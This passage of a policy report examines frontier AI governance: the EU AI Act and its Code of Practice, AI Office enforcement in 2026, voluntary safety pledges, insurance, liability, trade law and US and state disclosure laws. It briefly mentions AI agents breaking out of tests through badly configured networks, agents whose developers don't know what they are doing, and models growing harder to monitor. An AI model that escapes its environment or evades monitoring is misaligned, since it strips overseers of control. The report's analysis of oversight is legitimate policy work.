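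The Commission has since proposed changing the European standards system. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. The proposal would also let companies use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is complete, and let other standards organisations help in urgent or very specialised fields. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to consider it. Four years would be much too slow for tests of frontier models. Using intermediate results might help more, because a developer could get legal credit for following a good test method before the committee had finished the rest of the standard.

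### How the Code of Practice came about

The rules for general-purpose models are in a different chapter of the Act, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. They have applied since August 2025. Every provider has duties on documentation and copyright. Duties on testing, risk reduction, incidents and security apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

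These duties take up only a few lines of the Act, and a company can't tell from them how thorough an evaluation has to be. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting from autumn 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on it. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. After three published drafts, the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission and a board of representatives from the member states endorsed it a few weeks later.

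Drafting the Code took less than a year. It went far faster than JTC 21's work, partly because the chairs could decide on the text after hearing comments and no national body had a vote. The Commission chose the chairs and approved the result, so the Code has a public mandate that an industry consortium lacks. But participants who lost an argument had no formal appeal.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

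The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A developer that signs this chapter starts by writing a safety and security framework. The framework must define risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, list the safeguards for each tier, and explain how the developer will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer gives the framework to the AI Office and must keep it up to date.

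The developer then assesses the risks of each model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as research and past incidents, runs evaluations, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. This partly provides the link between test results and risk that Ziosi and colleagues found missing from company frameworks.

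Next, the developer compares the estimated risk with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for what the tests could have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, for example because the model is too good at cyberattacks, a developer that has signed the Code has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or not release it, and then assess the risk again.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or the developer searched early and properly but found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is understandable, since few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, but it means that a shortage of evaluators reduces scrutiny where testing is hardest.

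The developer records all of this in a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes any reports from the outside evaluators. The developer normally submits the report by the time the model goes on the market and doesn't have to wait for a reply.

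Another commitment concerns who inside the company is responsible for the risks. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on how to read it. Developers have to assign four roles: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. They also have to provide staff, money, information and computing power for these roles, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist for assigning the roles. (The Code has commitments on reporting serious incidents too, with deadlines that depend on the harm.)

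Each developer chooses its own limits, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but a signatory to the code has to justify them to a regulator. The AI Office can compare several companies' justifications and challenge the weakest, which a certifier auditing one company's management system can't do.

### Who signed and what it changes

When the Commission published its list of signatories at the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

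The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign the Code. Meta has the same duties as Google if it offers a comparable model in the EU, and xAI must still meet the duties on transparency and copyright. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that companies outside it may receive more requests for information. When setting a fine for a signatory, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

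Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which European Parliament Research stresses is available only through harmonised standards. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to those standards. The two may seem similar in ordinary supervision, because the AI Office is unlikely to start by taking action against companies that follow a text it has endorsed. They would differ more in a dispute, where a developer that followed a harmonised standard could insist that the Commission prove a breach of the requirements it covers, while a signatory could offer its compliance with the Code only as evidence.

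For frontier models, the advantage of this weaker protection is that the Commission could act under the Act itself if the Code missed an important danger, without first overcoming a presumption in the developer's favour. The disadvantage is that companies have less reason to sign, especially those with the most to hide.

### The AI Office's powers

During the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not enforce them against providers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision in this period as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, so he saw it first-hand, though from the companies' side.

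Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use the Commission's full set of powers. It can demand documents and information from providers. If the answers are insufficient, or there are signs of systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this evaluation, it can require access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Commission. The Commission can then require the provider to comply, add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market.

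The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose fines up to this limit for breaching the duties, refusing access or giving misleading information. For AI practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, the maximum is 7% of turnover.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act has no licensing step, and developers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. It is also unclear how far the powers reach inside a company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code covers the development of models that signatories later release, but a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may fall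 outside both the definition and the Code.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their models' hacking incidents before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026).

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or met the content of its three chapters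 another way. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, later described some of the questions in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. She described both as obligations under the AI Act. That is debatable for outside testing, because Article 55 requires evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but doesn't expressly require independent evaluators. The Code requires outside testing more clearly. If Meta tested its models only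 internally, the Commission would have to argue that this was inadequate under the Act.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, while it was still analysing the replies to the first requests. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety and security practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

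Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This does not fit well with the officials' account in July, although they were speaking only about incidents known then. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest answer to a request for information could leave out important facts, and the AI Office would have to examine logs or test the models itself.

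Virkkunen mentioned investigations as a possible next step. Reports up to early December describe no formal investigation of a frontier developer under the Act, no Commission-ordered evaluation and no fine. On 2 December the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it sent the questions under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

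Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and it makes sense to ask questions before opening a case. But three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to follow up its requests with its stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Uuk summarises their open letter to EU leaders, which has support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

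## What makes companies and states follow a standard

The AI Office can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act. Most of developers' safety promises have no regulator to enforce them, and a company that breaks one may face nothing worse than a critical news article. Between these extremes, customers, insurers and courts can make a voluntary standard expensive to ignore.

### Four signed pledges

Pledges are the weakest source of pressure and the quickest to arrange. RPC's *AI Regulation Globally* (2026) recounts that sixteen AI firms made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.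 None of the three later pledges contains a promise to stop under stated conditions.

The summits began in 2023 with the existential risks of frontier systems and progressively broadened, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In New Delhi in February 2026, companies committed to publish anonymised information on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists five global companies and four Indian ones among the signatories. Signatories remain free to choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The commitments may help officials who study jobs, but they have little bearing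 on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor examines the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single test method. Crowell & Moring report that Donald Trump described the accord's approach as corporate "self-policing".

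On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they still see a need to develop standards for the audits. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have set minimum standards for their controls.

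The Paris Call of 9 November (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) goes further in some respects. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this requires very little of them in a country whose authorities have set no standards. Support for independent evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which a company could use to refuse almost any evaluator.

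The list of signatories was still changing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Only the Dutch text includes verification among the areas that need immediate results. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

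| Pledge | Who signed | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds; no development or deployment above them | No designated checker; companies report publicly | No penalty |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Indian firms | Information on use; testing in more languages | No designated checker | No penalty |
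| White House, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with President Trump | Internal controls, an internal team, outside audits, board oversight | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |
| Paris, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting, common evaluation methods | Independent evaluators where "appropriate"; national authorities where they have standards | No penalty |

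Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four pledges. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, and Microsoft did the opposite. The pledges are a poor basis for common rules because each company can choose which ones to sign.

Critics of the Paris text worry more about the lack of follow-up than about its content. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text but that it would never work without regulators to pursue it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions.

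A pledge can still acquire some legal force unintentionally. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor would risk enforcement action. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise. Companies that try to enforce a pledge on each other also risk violating competition law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and that the accord's regular meetings on standards could lead to more.

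### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

Researchers can grade companies on the Seoul commitments because each signatory had to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had done so.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and two colleagues, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said which capability would make it pause development. These omissions are serious because the signatories had promised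 to define an intolerable risk and stop if they couldn't avoid it.

The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. Some of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management and later endorsed the Paris Call. Readers can still check each mark against the published framework.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies on testing, security and other matters. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on these commitments in a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and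 eleven companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so actual protection may be better than the scores suggest.

Both papers grade documents, but a company with good documents can still behave badly. One dispute about conduct involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company made available in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them, and the commitments gave nobody the authority to decide who was right.

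The record suggests that a pledge to deliver a document by a deadline will get most of the large companies to deliver one. There is no evidence yet that a pledge has made a company hold back a model it wanted to release.

### Buyers and insurers

Making a standard a condition of purchase can achieve more than a pledge, because a supplier that refuses loses the sale. The largest customers are often governments. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call governments' influence as buyers the "power of the purse", as opposed to the "power of the pen" with which governments write laws.

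The Pentagon has used its contracts to make suppliers follow a cybersecurity standard. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote a set of 110 security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information. For years, contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. The requirements have hardly changed, but since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in contract terms that require proof of compliance, including a third-party assessment for much of this work. A contractor that lies about its compliance can also face a suit for defrauding the government.

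A government could do the same with frontier models by buying only from developers that let an outsider test their models for cyberattack ability. The condition would need to cover the developer's whole business, or at least the whole life of the model, because a condition covering only the version sold to the government would leave out the research models that caused several of the incidents in 2026. The bigger difficulty is that governments want the best models. If only three or four companies make them, a ministry that has built its work around one company's model may be unwilling to give it up, and the company will know that.

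Insurers have a more direct interest in avoiding accidents because they pay for them. An insurer can charge less to a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, refuse to cover one that hasn't tested its agents, or pay out only if the company followed its own procedures. These measures work well for risks that produce many small claims, because the insurer can learn which precautions reduce those claims.

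Frontier AI has produced few insurance claims so far, and the worst accidents could be far too large for any insurer to cover. Some insurers have stopped covering AI instead of setting conditions for cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which supplies the standard wording for many American policies, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A business that loses its cover may ask its AI supplier for better evidence of safety, so even an exclusion creates some pressure. A developer with tens of billions in revenue can do without insurance unless the law requires it, as it does for drivers in most countries.

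### Standards in a negligence case

A company that causes harm through carelessness may have to pay for it. A court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and standards are an obvious reference. A developer that followed the accepted method for testing a model can present that as evidence that it took care, while one that ignored the method would have to explain why.

In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This means frontier AI developers can't protect themselves from liability simply by agreeing on a low standard.

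The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L (B < P × L). Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer €30 million and cut the chance of a €10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would prevent an expected loss of €50 million, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. Nobody knows these probabilities for a frontier model, so courts find it convenient to refer to a published standard.

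Legislators can give companies a strong reason to follow a standard by making compliance part of a legal defence. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. It offered them a defence if they had found and corrected a violation and were following NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001. If the standard is weak, however, the victims of discrimination bear the consequences.

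A developer's own safety framework might also be used against it in court, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove anything precise from the draft. Liability has two further limits. The victim of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model helped the attacker, or that better testing would have prevented the attack. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. For example, a company that could cause €500 billion of harm but has €50 billion in assets will take too little care, because it would bear only a tenth of the loss.

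The governments that signed the Paris Call accept that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses a border, but they haven't said who that should be.

### Standards in law

A legislature can also require companies to follow a standard. If the law names a particular edition, it may bind companies to outdated tests for years. If it refers to whichever edition is current, the private committee that writes the standard can change the law without a vote by legislators. US federal agencies must name the edition, which is democratic but poorly suited to AI, where models improve every few months.

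European harmonised standards are a compromise. Companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law, but they are free to comply in another way. Every company that wants to sell in the EU, including foreign ones, must meet the law's requirements. This ties the standards to market access, which is usually the strongest position a standard can have.

However, a legal duty can be almost as easy to ignore as a pledge. A New York City law, discussed by Faveri and colleagues, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that haven't had an independent bias audit in the past year. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some don't use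 such tools and the wording leaves employers to judge whether their tools count. But an inspector would have the same trouble telling which employers broke it, and the first fine is at most $500.

Companies would have a much stronger reason to follow a frontier AI rule if access to a large market depended on it, provided the rule left developers less freedom to decide whether it applied to them.

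### What trade law adds

Faveri and colleagues argue that when several countries put the same standard into their rules, new companies can enter those markets more easily and large companies are less able to seek out the most lenient country. World trade law pushes governments towards shared standards.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) requires governments to base mandatory product rules on a relevant international standard if one exists. A government can depart from the standard only where following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. If a government follows the standard in pursuit of such an aim, its rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

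An international standard helped Peru win a trade dispute with the EU over sardines in 2002. The EU allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru exported another species, and pointed to an international food standard that allowed the name with a qualification such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, and the EU changed its rule. The judges also held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would achieve the aim of the disputed rule. So if ISO published a weak test for dangerous AI capabilities, a government that preferred a stricter test would have a reasonable defence.

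Whether a standard counts as international also depends on who wrote it. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat an agreed definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna as an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A test that a consortium of AI companies wrote for itself would probably be refused that status for a similar reason. It might qualify if ISO and IEC adopted it, which is another reason for regular contact between the fast bodies and the formal ones.

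The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, which limits its application to frontier AI. A company that uses a model over the internet is probably buying a service. A robot with a model inside is clearly a good, but a model that a customer downloads is harder to classify. The WTO's agreement on services mentions international standards, but only as something to take into account when judging whether a country's rules respect its commitments.

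The second weakness is the exception for security. WTO members can take measures that they consider necessary for their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review whether such circumstances existed, but the United States holds that each country judges this for itself. A government that restricts a foreign model because the model can hack into power stations would invoke this exception. Finally, a country that loses a WTO case can often block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

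The agreement is therefore most useful for ordinary matters, such as test methods for AI in medical devices. It gives governments a reason to adopt international standards they don't strongly object to, but it can't make a reluctant government regulate frontier developers.

### How finance and aviation put pressure on countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, puts pressure on countries whose rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism are too weak. It writes international standards for these rules, though no treaty makes them binding. Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work in practice, and the FATF publishes the names of countries with serious gaps. Countries on the "grey list" agree to a plan to fix the gaps under closer monitoring. The FATF tells other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures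 to those on the "black list".

Being on the grey list hurts a country because banks examine its payments more closely, which costs money, and may stop doing business there. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was listed. Countries tend to be in some trouble already when they are listed, and the statistical controls may not fully account for that, but even half the estimated effect would be large enough to concern a finance minister.

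The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass the laws the FATF wanted. But passing a law is easier than making it work. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, to see whether they would ask for the identification that the standards require. Nearly half of the replies included no such request. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The pressure seems to have worked on the countries that faced it, but the powerful countries that helped to apply it faced much less.

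Aviation has a similar system with a firmer legal basis. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots, but only if the certificates meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can refuse the airline's flights, and they often take notice of the audit findings.

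In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had been certifying airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented its airlines from opening new routes there. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States didn't restore the top rating until 2025.

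According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, airlines on its safety audit register had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. This is weaker evidence than the Thai case, since careful airlines are more likely to seek an audit and IATA is reporting on its own programme.

Both systems depend on the listed country needing something from the others. Thailand needed landing rights, and a grey-listed country needs banks in New York and London. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and the countries that might list those two depend on them for models and, in many cases, chips. A list might work on a smaller country that invited in developers trying to escape regulation elsewhere, but it would be much less effective against the United States and China, where the danger is greatest, unless they agreed to apply it to each other.

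### When a fine is worth paying

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. This economic test goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime.

The AI Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, so a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying that much, the expected fine is €375 million. One in four is not especially pessimistic, since it results from an even chance that the regulator discovers the breach and an even chance that it then proves the breach and wins the appeal.

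Now suppose skipping the required tests lets the developer launch a model early, which raises its sales by 10% until the date the model would otherwise have launched. The developer keeps 40% of the extra revenue as profit.

| Head start | Extra profit | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €167 million | 11% |
| 3 months | €500 million | 33% |
| 6 months | €1 billion | 67% |
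| 12 months | €2 billion | No chance is high enough |

With an expected fine of €375 million, cheating is profitable if it gains a head start of more than about ten weeks. If the regulator would impose only half the maximum fine, the threshold falls to about five weeks.

These figures don't depend on the company's size, because the cap and the gain both grow with turnover, but they do depend on how fast it is growing. The EU calculates the cap from the previous year's turnover, so a developer whose sales have doubled since then has twice as much to gain relative to the fine. The model leaves out any lasting advantage from being first, such as customers who never switch. It also leaves out reasons not to skip tests, namely lawsuits, managers' fear of disgrace, and the possibility that the tests would prevent an expensive accident.

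Regulators can change the result most easily by raising p, the chance of a fine. Doubling p raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, and regulators can raise it through inspections or access to company logs without changing the cap. They can also threaten a larger penalty, such as a sales ban. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a three-month ban there would cost it €2.5 billion in sales. But even a penalty that outweighs the company's gain can be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else, and it cannot undo a catastrophe.

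### The June 2026 directive

The United States showed in June 2026 how strong a government's power over a developer can be. The directive on foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone for 18 days. At the hypothetical developer, 18 days without any sales would cost about €2.5 billion in revenue, far more than the maximum fine, and there would be no need to multiply it by the chance of getting caught. (Anthropic kept its other models running, so its own loss would have been a smaller share of its sales.)

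The Commerce Department acted under export controls, laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

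Officials had a case for moving quickly. They believed users could bypass the safeguards of very capable models, and a committee would have taken years to agree on a test for that. A government that waits for a perfect standard may be unable to respond to an emergency.

But the directive was a poor deterrent. A penalty gives companies a reason to follow a rule only if following it makes the penalty less likely. There was no published standard for how well a model's safeguards had to resist bypassing, so Anthropic had nothing to test against beforehand, and a rival couldn't learn from the case what to do differently. A company in that position may decide that good relations with the White House will protect it better than more testing.

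The same month, the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring). In August, the White House called in the leading developers to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government did not publish the rulebook and that smaller developers were unhappy about this, as they could lose access to a market for failing a test they weren't allowed to see.

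## What developers must disclose, and to whom

The White House kept its testing rulebook private, but developers hold far more of the information outsiders need about a model. Four instruments now require or encourage developers to share some of it: laws in California and New York, the EU's code for general-purpose models, and a voluntary reporting scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

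### Who can use the information

When a developer publishes a test result, researchers can look for mistakes in the method, customers can compare companies, and journalists can check whether the company kept its promises. Competitors and hackers can read the result too, so companies usually leave out the details.

A regulator that receives a report in confidence can see its details and ask about them, but the public has to trust that someone competent read the report.

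Other governments and developers mostly need practical warnings. If one company's agent escapes from a test through a badly configured network, other companies can check their own networks for the same error, and governments can search their systems for signs of intrusion. The Paris Call's shared repository could help. The organisation whose system the agent broke into needs the warning soonest, but none of the four instruments expressly requires the developer to warn it.

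### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

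A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, and intended uses.

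The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a developer could presumably meet the disclosure requirement on outside assessors by saying that it rarely uses them. But the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that were voluntary at Seoul. The developer can still change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it seems able to relax a threshold, release a model under it, and justify the change a few weeks later.

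Other information goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

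Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of €50 billion takes in about that much every ten minutes. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

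### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same grounds for redaction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models with some connection to the state and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

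California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. This slight difference in wording could give New York a better argument against a vague framework, although law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical.

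The bigger differences are in supervision. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at developers' expense and can add further reporting duties. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 for each day without a valid statement.

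### The EU code and the Hiroshima Process

Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports and, on request, a description of a model's architecture. Neither American law requires the description. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

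The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, but warned that the EU's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The code has no penalties of its own, but a company that conceals a serious incident may breach the AI Act and be fined under it.

The OECD reporting scheme has the widest reach but is the least binding. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks called the Hiroshima Process, and organisations can report to the OECD on how they follow it. The OECD (2025) invited the first reports by 15 April 2025 and has accepted others at any time since. Under the latest version of the framework, organisations that only deploy or provide AI systems can also report. Each organisation decides how much to reveal and faces no penalty for not reporting.

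### How quickly developers must report an incident

The deadlines below come from the two state laws and the EU code. The OECD scheme has none for incidents.

| Instrument | Type of incident | Deadline | Counted from | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
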